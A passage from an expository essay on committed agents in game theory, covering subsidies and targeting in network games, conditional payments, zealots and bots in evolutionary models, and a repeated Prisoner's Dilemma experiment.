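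If the outer agents pay the 0.54 and the centre receives all of it, total welfare stays at 5.22. Each outer agent would pay 0.18 and be 0.17 better off than at the start. But each would prefer that the other two paid, so raising the subsidy is itself a public goods problem.

A subsidy uses up resources when collecting the money discourages useful work, when someone has to check that the centre really is putting in 3, or when people spend effort on qualifying for the payment. With a gain of 0.78 and a payment of 0.54, the scheme breaks even if it wastes about 1.4 units for each unit paid. It can tolerate that much waste only because the payment depends on reaching exactly 3. A subsidy of 1.04 on every unit of the centre's effort would also bring it to 3, but the payment would total 3.12, so waste of a quarter of a unit per unit paid would cancel the gain. Under that subsidy the centre would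 no longer be a committed agent, since it would still cut its effort whenever its neighbours cut theirs.

### Efforts that replace each other

In the local public goods of Bramoullé and Kranton, β is in effect negative, because an agent only makes up what its neighbours do not supply. Suppose that each unit costs its producer 1 and that access to x units is worth 2√x. Each agent then wants 1 unit, where the marginal benefit, 1/√x, equals the cost. The same star has two equilibria. In one, the centre supplies 1 and the three outer agents nothing, so the centre gets 2 − 1 = 1 and the others 2 each, for a total of 7. In the other, each outer agent supplies 1 and the centre nothing, so the outer agents get 1 each and the centre 2√3 = 3.46, for a total of 6.46.

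A committed contributor makes its neighbours contribute less, which can raise or lower total welfare. In a network of one centre linked to three outer agents, holding the centre at an effort of 1 when the outer agents are contributing makes all three stop. Total effort falls from 3 to 1, and welfare rises from 6.46 to 7. If the centre is contributing and one outer agent is held at 1, the centre stops, and the other two outer agents start because they no longer have a contributing neighbour. Total effort rises from 1 to 3, and welfare falls from 7 to 6.46. Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) found more generally that specialisation benefits society when the contributors are collectively linked to many agents.

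No payment is needed to sustain the commitment in either case, because a held agent whose neighbours have stopped contributing would not gain by stopping too. But the agent is worse off than before the commitment. The centre's payoff falls from 3.46 to 1, so it would need a large payment to start contributing.

The better equilibrium is also fragile. According to Huang and colleagues, such an equilibrium is stable if every free rider has several contributing neighbours, but when only the centre contributes, each outer agent has just one. Suppose the centre slips to 0.9. The outer agents each supply the missing 0.1, so the centre needs to supply only 0.7. They then go up to 0.3 and the centre goes down to 0.1, after which they go up to 0.9 and the centre stops contributing. A centre that never reduced its effort would prevent this and keep the whole group in the better equilibrium, even though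 people do more work in the outcome it prevents.

Neighbours cannot contribute less than zero, which limits how much effort a committed agent can displace. If the centre is held at 2, the outer agents stay at zero and all four have twice as much of the good. Welfare rises to 9.31, and the centre would gain only 0.17 by going back to 1. In the other equilibrium, holding one outer agent at 2 does not change anyone else's effort, because the centre is already at zero and the other two are not linked to the held agent. Bramoullé and Kranton describe in their 2015 chapter how an agent on the path between two others can absorb the effect of one on the other. The centre still benefits from the extra unit, and welfare rises by 0.36, entirely through this direct effect.

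### Whom to pay

When efforts reinforce each other, a planner can choose whom to hold using the measures that Ballester and colleagues devised for removing agents. An agent's Bonacich centrality counts the paths that start from it, with longer paths counting for less, and its equilibrium effort is proportional to this count. Intercentrality is the total effort that the group loses when the agent leaves. It follows from their formulas that intercentrality divided by centrality is how much total effort rises for each extra unit of effort by a held agent. For the star's centre this ratio is 1.6, so each extra unit draws another 0.6 from the outer agents.

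Their main example has eleven players. Player 1 connects two groups of five in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Player 2 belongs to one of the groups and is linked to player 1. When β is 0.1, holding player 2, who has more links, adds a little more effort per unit than holding player 1 (1.74 against 1.67). When β is 0.2, holding player 1 adds more (5.0 against 4.4), because long paths count for more and many of them pass through player 1. The choice of agent can therefore change with the strength of the interaction even if the network stays the same. Ballester and colleagues also warn against choosing several targets one at a time. When β is 0.2, the best single player to remove is player 1, but the best pair is player 2 and a counterpart in the other group.

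In *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2017) study a planner with a limited budget who changes each agent's b rather than fixing anyone's effort. The cost is the sum of the squares of the changes, so one large change costs more than several small ones with the same total. When efforts reinforce each other and the budget is large, the planner should raise each agent's b in proportion to its eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for agents whose neighbours also score high. By their formula, the star's centre should get a change about 1.5 times as large as each outer agent's if the budget is tiny and about 1.7 times as large if it is huge.

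When neighbours' efforts replace each other, raising b for both is wasteful because each one's extra effort discourages the other. The planner should instead split the network into two sides with most links running between them, then encourage one side and discourage the other. In the public goods version of the model, equilibrium welfare is minus the sum of squared efforts, so people are best off when they have the good without working for it. With enough money, the planner gives everyone the full amount, so no one needs to be committed to effort.

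Galeotti and colleagues count an increase in b as a real gain to the agent, as it would be if training made the work more rewarding. If the planner just hands over money, somebody else loses what the agent gains. Raising the centre's b by 1.04 gives a welfare of 8.34 by their measure, and subtracting the 3.12 paid to the centre brings this back to 5.22.

Galeotti and colleagues' results cast some doubt on the idea of paying only a few agents. They show that a planner spreads its budget when costs rise faster than the size of the change, and concentrates it on a single agent when costs rise in proportion. In the star, the price of commitment rises faster than the change, because temptation grows with the square of the gap between an agent's committed effort and its best response. If the 0.54 is spread over all four agents, with 0.30 to the centre for an effort of 2.97 and 0.08 to each outer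 agent for 1.99, nobody gains by deviating and total welfare is 5.69, compared with 5.22 when only the centre is paid. Paying only the centre is still better if each additional agreement costs more than about 0.16 to negotiate and monitor. The case for a few committed agents therefore depends heavily on fixed costs per agent, which these models leave out.

Allmis and Merlino (2023), in *Homophily and Specialization in Networks*, studied players who contribute to two public goods and pay for their own links. They found that a planner with a small budget should spend it on players who already specialise in providing a good, and that a planner with a larger budget should spend it on a single player.

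### Promising payments to the others

So far, the committed agent has received payments, but it could also promise to make them. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies leaders who commit to an action and also to paying other players if a particular outcome occurs. When there is one follower and the leader commits to a definite action, the leader can get any response by promising to pay the follower what it would gain by choosing its best alternative instead.

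In the star, the outer agents have no links to each other, so the centre can deal with each of them separately. Suppose it holds its own effort at 3 and promises each outer agent a payment for an effort of 2.2. Without the payment, an outer agent's best effort would be 1.60, so the payment must be at least 0.6²/2 = 0.18. Each outer agent's additional 0.6 is worth 0.2 × 3 × 0.6 = 0.36 to the centre. After paying all three the minimum, the centre earns 1.92, more than the 1.65 it had when nobody was held, and total welfare is 5.76. With conditional payments, the centre would need no subsidy, but it would need a way to make its promises to hold its effort and to pay believable.

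Some games require both kinds of commitment. In an example from Sauerberg and Oesterheld, the leader chooses between actions A and B, and the follower between X, Y and Z. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

| Follower's choice | Leader plays A | Leader plays B |
|---|---|---|
| X | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Y | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| Z | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

B is always better than A for the leader, so the follower chooses Y, and the payoffs are 0 for the leader and 2 for the follower. The leader would like the follower to choose X, but X is never better for the follower than Z without a payment, and Y is too attractive unless there is some chance of A. The leader can commit to playing A a third of the time and promise to pay 1 whenever the outcome is B and X. All three choices then give the follower 2/3 on average. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the follower breaks the tie in the leader's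 favour, so the leader earns 1/3 on average.

Total welfare has fallen from 2 to 1, however, because the leader was pursuing its own payoff. The same thing happens in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. A leader that commits to cooperating has to pay the follower 1 to cooperate too, which leaves the leader with 0. A leader that commits to defecting also pays 1 for the follower's cooperation but is left with 1. A selfish leader therefore defects, and total welfare is 1 instead of the 2 that mutual cooperation would bring. How much conditional payments help the group depends on the aims of whoever makes them.

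They are also hard to design for larger groups. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that the leader's best commitment can be computed quickly for one follower, but that the problem is NP-hard for two or more followers who move simultaneously. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly as the game grows. The star avoids this difficulty because its outer agents do not affect one another.

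### Paying for promises that people can break

More cooperation can leave a group worse off if commitment is costly. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) models this with the payoffs of the donation game above, plus the option to exit. If either player exits, both get σ, which lies between 0 and 1. Before playing, each player decides whether to accept a joint commitment. If both accept, each pays a cost ε to maintain it, but either can still defect or exit. Players change strategy by copying others who earn more, so the model has no committed agents.

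Without rewards, the exit option made players slightly more willing to promise, but they then left. Cooperation fell to nearly zero as soon as promising cost anything. Song and Han added an institution that pays a reward u to players who keep their promise. Under a strict rule, only players who promised and cooperated received it. When exit was worth 0.1, a reward above roughly 0.75 moved the population from defection to widespread cooperation, even if promising had a high cost.

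Song and Han treat the reward as a pure transfer, so it cancels out of total welfare, but ε does not. Two players who promise and cooperate add 1 − ε each. If ε is 1.2 and the reward is 1.5, each of them receives 1.3 and has reason to keep cooperating, yet the population is 0.2 per player worse off than if everyone had defected. Even at a lower ε, as long as it is above 1 − σ, the population would do better if everyone walked away without promising anything.

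A more flexible rule also rewarded players who promised and then exited. This encouraged some players to promise, leave and collect the money, so cooperation was lower than under the strict rule. But when exit paid well and the reward was 0.5 or less, total welfare was higher under the flexible rule, because the strict rule discouraged players from taking a good outside option. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2 shifted the advantage back towards the strict rule. For a committed agent, the equivalent of ε would be the cost of proving its commitment, which a subsidy based only on its lost earnings would leave out.

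### What the calculations take for granted

Choosing a policy for the star requires knowing β, which measures how strongly people respond to each other. If β is 0.1 instead of 0.2, holding the centre at 3 lowers total welfare from 2.83 to 2.21, so a planner who overestimated β by a factor of two would make the group worse off. The policy breaks even at a β of about 0.14. If β is negative, the neighbours reduce their effort when the centre raises its own. The games in Bramoullé and Kranton's chapter also assume that everyone moves at once and has complete information, both strong assumptions for a real network.

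Cooperation also does not decay in the reinforcing game. After a small disturbance, efforts in the star return to 1.82 and 1.36 by themselves. Holding the centre at high effort raises the level at which the others settle, and they return to the old level when it is released. There is no critical mass, because ordinary agents' effort rises linearly with the committed agents' effort. The model can explain why a committed agent might be worth having, but it is little help in understanding cooperation that builds up and then decays. The public goods star is closer to that case, since one small deviation there can undo a good outcome.

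The theory's main limitation is that it assumes agents make best responses without showing that they do. Language models often do not. In *ToMPO*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had several models play a repeated version of the Ballester game in which the agents also chose their links. They scored how close the agents' efforts came to the calculated optimum, with 1 for an exact match and 0 for errors as large as the optimum. In a version with differing agents and a cap on effort, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.99, GPT-4o 0.85, OpenAI's o3 0.63 and GPT-4o-mini 0.01. These are older models and each score is based on three simulations, but the agents had been told the rules of the game. People in an office or a village have to guess the rules, and they may respond to a hard-working colleague with admiration, resentment or relief, which the payoff formula leaves out.

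## Evolutionary theory: fixed players among people who copy success

Evolutionary game theory assumes that people copy those who earn more, rather than working out their best response. Some models of such populations include agents that never change their behaviour, which theorists call zealots, facilitators or bots.

Fixed agents can influence copiers by changing what the copiers earn or by being copied themselves. In models where they only affect earnings, no number of unconditional cooperators makes cooperation the more likely outcome. In models where they can also be copied, a few per cent can convert a whole population, provided that people don't care too much about payoffs.

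### Bots that change what others earn

Fu and colleagues model a network in which every position has k neighbours. Bots occupy a share p of the positions, chosen at random, and ordinary agents occupy the rest. An ordinary agent either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects on all of them. At each step, one randomly chosen ordinary agent reconsiders and copies one of its neighbours, but never a bot. The chance that it copies a particular ordinary neighbour is proportional to e^(β × that neighbour's earnings), where β again sets how strongly earnings affect copying. On rare occasions (once in 10,000 steps in the simulations), the agent chooses at random instead of copying.

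Because random choices are so rare, the ordinary agents nearly always all do the same thing. Occasionally a lone cooperator appears among defectors, or a lone defector among cooperators, and either dies out or takes over. The long-run share of cooperators is therefore roughly the fraction of time the population spends cooperating. Fu and colleagues count cooperation as favoured when this share is above one half, which happens when a lone cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a lone defector is to take over a population of cooperators. This is a modest standard, since a population that cooperates 51% of the time would meet it.

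In the donation game without bots, cooperation is favoured when the benefit b is greater than k·c, where c is the cost of helping one neighbour and k is the number of neighbours. With four neighbours, the benefit has to be more than four times the cost. Copying makes neighbours alike, so cooperators tend to have more cooperating neighbours than defectors do. When a cooperator and a defector compete to be copied, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour, which is worth b, but it bears a cost of c for each of its k neighbours.

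Bots change both sides of this comparison. Fu and colleagues look at reciprocating bots and at neutral bots, which neither give nor receive anything. Cooperation is favoured if the share of bots exceeds

(k·c/b − 1)/(k − 1) for reciprocating bots, and

(k − b/c)/(k − 1) for neutral bots.

With four neighbours, the thresholds are these:

| | b/c = 2 | b/c = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocating bots | 33% | 5% |
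| Neutral bots | 67% | 17% |

With reciprocating bots, the condition can be rearranged as b × [1 + (k − 1)p] > k·c. The cooperator still helps all k neighbours at a cost of c each, but it now also gets b from each bot, which a defector doesn't. The number of bots is (k − 1)p because one neighbour is the agent about to copy someone, which can't be a bot. With neutral bots, the rearranged condition is b > c × [1 + (k − 1)(1 − p)]. The benefit is still b, but the cooperator helps only its ordinary neighbours.

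When b/c is 2, an agent that calculates its best response cooperates only if more than half of its neighbours are reciprocating bots. Copiers need only a third, because clusters of cooperators provide some of the incentive. The copiers' threshold rises with the number of neighbours, k, reaching 44% at ten neighbours and approaching c/b, the calculating agent's threshold, for large k.

### Why more bots eventually hurt

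Fu and colleagues simulated a network of 800 positions with four neighbours each and b/c at 3.5. Cooperation was highest when bots held between 40% and 50% of the positions, and fell beyond that. They also give an approximate formula for the long-run share of cooperators among ordinary agents. With the settings of their simulation, it yields the following values, including a column for bots that always cooperate, which they did not plot:

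| Share of bots | Reciprocating | Neutral | Always cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| 20% | 69% | 51% | 44% |
| 40% | 78% | 55% | 46% |
| 60% | 73% | 55% | 48% |
| 80% | 61% | 53% | 49% |

The last two rows are less reliable, because the formula and the simulations diverge once bots outnumber ordinary agents.

In each column the share ends up near one half, because an agent surrounded by bots has few others to copy. An agent with three ordinary neighbours can favour the one that earns most, but an agent with only one copies that neighbour whatever it earns, so incentives no longer matter and cooperation and defection spread equally well. Fu and colleagues add that a dense scatter of bots breaks up clusters of cooperators and blocks the paths along which cooperation could reach defectors. By the formula, though, a population with reciprocating bots in 60% of the positions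 is still far more cooperative than one without any bots.

The best share of bots rises as the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperation (b/c) falls. For reciprocating bots, the formula puts it at almost 60% when b/c = 2. A network made up mostly of bots isn't much like a community with a few committed leaders, and even the 40% in the easier case is a large share. There, though, 5% is enough to make cooperation favoured and 20% raises cooperation to 69%, so most of the gain comes well before the optimum.

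The share of cooperators is also a poor guide to welfare. With b = 1.4 and c = 0.4, which gives the same ratio of 3.5, the average ordinary agent earns 4 × 0.42 = 1.68 without bots. Adding 40% neutral bots makes it more likely to cooperate but lowers its earnings to 1.33, because it has on average only 2.4 neighbours to exchange anything with. With 40% reciprocating bots, it earns 3.14. These bots lose nothing, since they cooperate only with agents that cooperate with them.

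### Bots that always cooperate

Fu and colleagues give a general threshold for any fixed rule, and it settles the case of the unconditional cooperator. Its denominator is k − 1 multiplied by

2(α_C − α_D) + T + P − R − S,

where α_C is what a cooperator gets from a bot and α_D is what a defector gets. R, S, T and P are the payoffs between ordinary agents: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and T and S for the defector and the cooperator when only one cooperates. In the donation game these are b − c, −c, b and 0, so T + P − R − S = 2c.

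A cooperator gets b − c from a bot that always cooperates, and a defector gets b. The difference α_C − α_D is therefore −c, and the denominator is −2c + 2c = 0, so there is no threshold. The condition for cooperation to be favoured remains b > k·c, whatever the share of bots. This is a deduction from the published formula. It holds because a cooperator loses c to each bot, as it would to any other neighbour, and defectors get the same b from bots.

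The last column of the table still rises from 42% towards 50% because the bots reduce the number of neighbours available to copy, not because they persuade anyone. Having fewer neighbours to copy weakens every pressure, including the pressure against cooperation.

Total welfare still rises with 40% unconditional cooperators. The average payoff over all agents, bots included, is 2.71, compared with 1.68 without the bots. With the same bots, the average would have been 2.61 if ordinary agents had kept cooperating 42% of the time, so about nine-tenths of the gain comes from the bots' own cooperation.

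The deduction assumes, as the formula does, that bots sit at random positions, everyone has the same number of neighbours, and nobody copies a bot. It also assumes weak selection, meaning that earnings only slightly affect whom an agent copies. In the simulated network, with β at 0.002, an agent with the highest possible earnings is only 1.4% more likely to be copied than one with the lowest. Fu and colleagues say that their results may not hold under strong selection.

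The article also reports simulations in which large language models controlled the bots, following one of three policies. Generous bots were slow to punish and quick to reciprocate, harsh ones were closer to tit-for-tat but punished only for a limited time, and insistent ones always cooperated. The bots were placed either at random or at the hubs of small networks in which some agents had many more neighbours than others. These simulations also had a critical share and an optimal share, both of which depended on how strictly the bots policed their neighbours. The article gives no separate threshold for the insistent bots, which would have been the most useful comparison with the calculation above. Because the ordinary agents were still simulated copiers, the runs show that a language model can carry out such a policy but show little about how people would react to it.

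### Committed agents as models to copy

Fixed agents have a different effect when ordinary agents can copy them. Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, studied a very large population in which everyone plays everyone else. Mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1, defecting against a cooperator gives T, which is more than 1, and the other two outcomes give 0. There are y zealots, who always cooperate, for every ordinary agent, so y = 0.05 means five zealots per hundred ordinary agents. An agent's fitness, the weight it carries when others choose whom to copy, is 1 − w + w × (its average payoff). When w is 0, payoffs have no effect on fitness, and when w is 1, fitness equals the average payoff.

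In each step, a randomly chosen ordinary agent copies someone from the whole population, zealots included, with probability proportional to fitness. Suppose that almost all ordinary agents already cooperate. A defector has a higher fitness than a cooperator, but the zealots add to the number of cooperators available for copying. If there are five zealots per hundred ordinary agents, a defector has to be more than 5% fitter than a cooperator for defection to gain ground. In general, everyone ends up cooperating when

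T ≤ 1 + y/w.

When T = 1.5, full cooperation takes five zealots per hundred at w = 0.1 and fifty at w = 1. With fewer zealots, cooperation is partial. For example, at w = 1, ten zealots per hundred keep 20% of the ordinary agents cooperating when T = 1.5, but only 7% when T = 2.5.

The result doesn't depend on how many ordinary agents cooperate at the start, so a few zealots among universal defectors do as well as the same number in a population where cooperation is already common. Cooperation rises steadily with the number of zealots until it reaches 100%, with no critical mass. Masuda also tested imperfect zealots, which cooperated with some probability when their turn came and otherwise copied like everyone else. When that probability was 0.9, the outcome was much the same as with perfect zealots. The number of zealots mattered a good deal more than how reliably they cooperated.

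These payoffs are kinder to cooperators than those of the donation game, because cooperating with a defector costs nothing. For the donation game, the copying rule from the opening discussion gives a neater answer: a defector copies a cooperator with probability 1/(1 + e^(βc)), and a cooperator copies a defector with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βc)). In a large population where everyone meets everyone, the gap in earnings is always c, since zealots benefit cooperators and defectors alike. The two flows balance when the number of cooperating ordinary agents per zealot is

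1/(e^(βc) − 1).

With c = 1 and β = 1, the formula gives 0.58 ordinary cooperators per zealot, so ten zealots among a hundred ordinary agents keep about six of them cooperating. With β = 0.1 it gives 9.5, and ten zealots keep 95 cooperating. Each cooperator adds b − c to total welfare, so the formula also gives the ratio of the induced effect to the direct effect. The zealots' own contributions make up more than half of the total effect at β = 1 and about a tenth at β = 0.1.

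So the strength of selection decides nearly everything. To judge what strength is realistic, Masuda cites an experiment in which people failed to imitate the most successful behaviour about 30% of the time, which he reads as fairly weak selection. That may still be too strong for a few zealots to convert everyone. If a cooperator who compared earnings with a defector switched 70% of the time, and a defector switched the other way 30% of the time, the population would settle at 0.75 ordinary cooperators per zealot. To convert everyone, the zealots would have to outnumber the ordinary agents. This estimate is crude because the 30% averages over large and small differences in earnings, but it suggests that the striking results at w = 0.1 are at the optimistic end.

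### How long a takeover lasts

In a finite population, even one zealot who always cooperates ensures that all the ordinary agents eventually cooperate. If they all defect, one of them will sooner or later copy the zealot, but once they all cooperate, there is no defector left to copy. Nakajima and Masuda (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots*, therefore asked how long this takes.

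They found two very different answers, which for the game above depend on whether T is below or above Masuda's threshold of 1 + m/w, where m is again the number of zealots per ordinary agent. Below the threshold, a population of N ordinary agents needs a number of steps proportional to N ln N. One agent reconsiders at each step, so each agent reconsiders on average a number of times proportional to ln N, which is about 7 for a thousand agents. Above the threshold, the number of steps grows like √N × e^(γN), where γ is a positive number that depends on the payoffs and on m.

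Suppose there are twenty zealots per hundred ordinary agents, with T = 1.5 and w = 1. Cooperation among the ordinary agents soon reaches about 40% and hovers there. Only an improbable run of luck can raise it to 100%. By their formula, γ is about 0.085, so doubling the population from 100 to 200 makes the wait for full cooperation more than 6,000 times longer. In any group of realistic size, cooperation therefore stays near 40%.

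Nakajima and Masuda also proved that takeover is fast in any two-strategy game if selection is weak enough. In the example, w has to be below 0.4, though adding zealots raises that limit.

They also noticed a link between the copying route and the payoff route. When almost everyone cooperates and w = 1, defection fails if T < 1 + m. The same condition would apply if nobody copied the zealots but each cooperator got an extra payoff of m from them, and defectors got nothing. Other theorists had studied such agents, called cooperation facilitators, which work much like reciprocating bots. So in this case, unconditional cooperators, who don't reward cooperation selectively, support it as much by being available to copy as facilitators do by rewarding cooperators.

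### Where a critical mass appears

None of this yields a tipping point, a share of committed agents below which little happens and above which nearly everyone switches. Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, looked for a tipping point in three games, using the copying rule with β between 1 and 100. In all three games, the payoff was 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. The games differed in the payoffs T to a lone defector and S to a lone cooperator.

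In the stag hunt, the best response is to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Universal cooperation and universal defection are both stable, so a population can get stuck in defection, the worse of the two. In simulations of 10,000 agents with β = 10, cooperation among ordinary agents stayed near zero until zealots, who always cooperate, made up about 15% of the population. It then jumped to 100%.

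Their equations for an infinite population put the threshold at about 0.4 zealots per ordinary agent when β is 10, and at about 0.08 when β is 1. They saw no such effect when β was 100. At a ratio of 0.4, zealots make up 29% of the whole population, nearly twice the 15% in the simulations. Part of the reason may be that simulated agents judged each other on about ten random games, and this noise has the same effect as weaker selection.

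The dependence on β makes sense because β sets how carefully people copy success. In the version of the game with T = 0.5 and S = −0.5, cooperators earn more than defectors only if more than half of the population cooperates. If everyone else defected, zealots would have to make up half of the population to reach that point. But if people copy somewhat carelessly, a few start cooperating earlier and count towards the half, so fewer zealots are needed.

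In the prisoner's dilemma, which includes the donation game, cooperation did not jump in a well-mixed population at any β. Zealots had almost no influence under strong selection, and cooperation rose gradually under weak selection. Cardillo and Masuda do report a critical mass for a copying rule like the one in Masuda's earlier model, but their numbers are inconsistent. In their text it is 0.3 for all three games, while in their table it is 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma and 0.06 for the stag hunt, with none for the third game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it seems safest to read the critical mass as the point at which the last defectors disappear, which the population approaches gradually.

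The third game is hawk-dove, in which the best response is to do the opposite of one's partner. With T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, half of the population cooperates when there are no zealots. Under strong selection, cooperation settles where the two behaviours have equal payoffs, which is still half of the population when zealots are counted. Adding 20 zealots to 100 ordinary agents therefore gives 60 cooperators, including the zealots, and the number of ordinary cooperators falls from 50 to 40. Committed contributors displace others here for the same reason as in the public goods network of Bramoullé and Kranton. With β = 1, however, adding zealots raised cooperation among ordinary agents in this game too.

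Network structure matters mainly when some agents have many more links than others. Cardillo and Masuda placed zealots at random among 1,000 agents with an average of six links, and started everyone else as a defector. In the prisoner's dilemma with β = 10, zealots did little to raise cooperation on networks where agents had similar numbers of links. On a network with a few large hubs, cooperation rose considerably once zealots made up more than about 25% of the population.

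That result depends on adding up an agent's payoffs over all its links. A hub surrounded by cooperators then earns far more than anyone else, and others copy it. When Cardillo and Masuda instead divided each agent's payoff by its number of links, the hub-heavy network behaved differently. It's debatable whether people in real groups look at a colleague's total success or their success per relationship. Cardillo and Masuda also placed the zealots at random, and they suggest that choosing the positions deliberately could lower the number required.

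### Tasks that need a minimum number of contributors

Many joint efforts fail completely unless enough people take part. *Zealots lower coordination barriers but undermine cooperation in multiplayer games* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the stag hunt to joint efforts of this kind. *Unwavering cooperators make group efforts easier to start but harder to sustain* (Dolan, 2026) describes a set-up in which randomly formed groups play once and each member contributes one unit or nothing. If enough members contribute, the pot is multiplied and shared among the whole group. Otherwise, the contributors lose what they put in. Ordinary agents can't tell zealots from other contributors.

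Dong and colleagues found that a minority of zealots makes cooperation easier to start but lowers the level at which it settles. Both effects can be seen in groups of five that need at least three contributors, with a multiplication factor of 4. Contributing is worthwhile when it's likely to bring the group up to three. If few people in the population contribute, the group will probably fail anyway, and if nearly everybody does, it will probably succeed without one more. Contributing therefore earns more than not contributing only when between 41% and 82% of the population contributes.

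Without zealots, cooperation falls to zero if it starts below 41% and settles at 82% if it starts above. When zealots make up 20% of the population, the same 41% threshold and 82% final level apply to everyone together, so among ordinary agents the threshold falls to 27% and the final level to 77%. If zealots make up more than 41%, ordinary agents have no threshold to cross.

As long as ordinary agents respond only to earnings, total contribution in this example is 82% with or without zealots, because ordinary agents contribute a bit less when zealots contribute more. Zealots lose nothing in the end, since contributors and non-contributors earn the same at the point where the population settles. They help only by getting the population over the barrier, so they add nothing if it is already over. Whether they would help a group whose cooperation is declining depends on whether it has slipped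 below the barrier yet.

Spatial structure can worsen the effect of zealots. Dolan describes a 2023 simulation of a public goods game on a network in which a moderate share of zealots lowered overall cooperation. Nearby free riders benefited from the zealots' contributions, and the zealots blocked the growth of clusters of ordinary cooperators. The blocking resembles the effect of too many bots in the model of Fu and colleagues, but here it occurs with a moderate number of zealots.

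### Cooperators with many links

Populations of copiers can also produce leaders without anyone appointing them. Zimmermann, Eguíluz and San Miguel, in *Cooperation, adaptation and the emergence of leadership*, simulated 10,000 agents who each copied the neighbour with the highest payoff in a prisoner's dilemma. A defector with a neighbour who had a higher payoff could also replace a link to another defector with one to a random agent, who might be a cooperator it could exploit.

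The defectors' search for new links increased cooperation. A defector that linked to a cooperator richer than itself copied that cooperator and started cooperating, and the cooperator became richer still because it now had another cooperating neighbour. With an average of eight links and a temptation payoff of 1.75 (against 1 for mutual cooperation), 98% of agents ended up cooperating, compared with 3% when links were fixed. The best-connected cooperator, which Zimmermann and colleagues call the leader, had 57 links on average. Defectors earned more than cooperators on average, but the few that remained had only cooperators as neighbours, and each of those neighbours was copying someone richer.

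These leaders were ordinary agents that kept cooperating because it benefited them, and they could lose their role. When Zimmermann and colleagues switched the leader to defection in one run, cooperation collapsed across the network, then fluctuated before recovering. The same change in another agent usually caused only a brief disturbance. In some other runs, the leader was no longer the richest agent, and the population ended in complete defection.

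A committed agent that held the leader's position and never switched would remove one cause of the collapses, though Zimmermann and colleagues did not try this. The other cause would remain. If a defector with a higher income turned up next to the leader's followers, they would copy the defector whatever the leader did, because the leader's influence in this model comes from its wealth.

### What decides between the two routes

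Models give different results for unconditional cooperators depending on whether ordinary agents treat a committed agent as one of themselves. In both kinds of model, a committed agent's gifts give nobody a reason to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma like Masuda's, the gifts increase the temptation to defect, because there are more cooperators to exploit. But in the copying models, people choose whom to imitate partly at random, so they imitate cooperators more often when there are more of them, and committed agents always remain available to imitate.

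This matters when the committed agent is a machine, or a person known to be paid for cooperating. People who see a colleague stay late may do the same. If they know that the colleague gets a bonus for it or is a piece of software, they may not treat the behavior as an example. A subsidy that keeps an agent committed could therefore stop others from copying that agent. Neither kind of model can settle whether this happens, since each assumes an answer.

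A designer who does not know whether people will copy the agents has a reason to prefer reciprocating ones, which work through earnings even if nobody copies them. Reciprocating agents sometimes defect, however. In the model of Fu and colleagues, people do not imitate this defection because they never copy bots. If people did copy them, a reciprocating bot surrounded by defectors would be one more defector to imitate and would not help start cooperation from nothing.

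### From copying rules to people

These models describe the long run, which can be very long. The simulations of Fu and colleagues average over four billion steps in a network of 800 agents, which gives each agent at least five million chances to change its strategy. The 40% optimum describes how often such a population cooperates over that span, so a manager can't use it to predict what will happen to a team of twelve over six months. The simulated population also flips between extremes, rather than gradually losing cooperation.

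Agents in the models also have no memory and treat every neighbour alike. They can't resent a free rider, get tired, or keep cooperating with one person while giving up on another. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on mixed populations of people and machines, treats models with hard-coded agents as useful for intuition but well short of capturing current autonomous agents. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that people may not change their strategies as their model assumes.

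Most of these models also leave out people who are committed to defecting, although a real group may contain some. *Social viscosity with zealots*, by Shela and Arefin, includes both kinds. The models also assume that committed cooperators exist without explaining why. Masuda points out that evolution would not produce zealots in his model, and suggests that they may value the outcome differently from everyone else and so face no dilemma. He mentions military service, team sports and perhaps charity campaigns as places to find them. If he is right, the cheapest committed agents are people who would cooperate anyway, so a subsidy would be better spent on finding them than on persuading others.

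The clearest prediction to test on people is that unconditional cooperators will have little effect unless others imitate them fairly freely. The experiment in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) is consistent with this. Contributions to a public good fell by similar amounts over ten rounds whether the bot in the group always cooperated, reciprocated or gave nothing. However, the experiment was short and had only one bot per group.

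## A month-long experiment: people who would not defect first

Unlike the copiers in evolutionary models, people remember and plan, so in a game of known length they can see that cooperation is likely to fail at the end. In August 2015, Mao and colleagues had the same people play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma hundreds of times to find out how far this foresight would erode cooperation. Players defected earlier and earlier in the game for about a week, after which the timing stabilized. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the 38% of players who would not defect first, and their simulations suggest that about 10% would have been enough to prevent a complete collapse of cooperation.

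### How cooperation unravels

In each round, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator 1. These are the payoffs of the ten-round game in the opening discussion, doubled and then raised by 3, so defecting still earns more whatever the partner does, here by 2. Over ten rounds, two players who always cooperate earn 50 each, and two who always defect earn 30 each.

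Backward induction predicts that two selfish players will defect from the first round. Real players approach that outcome through experience and may never reach it. Someone whose partner defects in round ten may start defecting in round ten too, then find that defecting first earns more and switch to round nine. Economists call this gradual shift *unravelling*. It is easiest to follow among players who use *threshold strategies*. These players cooperate until a chosen round or until their partner defects, whichever comes first, and then defect until the end. Against a partner who plans to defect from round eight, the best reply is to defect from round seven.

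### The chance of a committed partner

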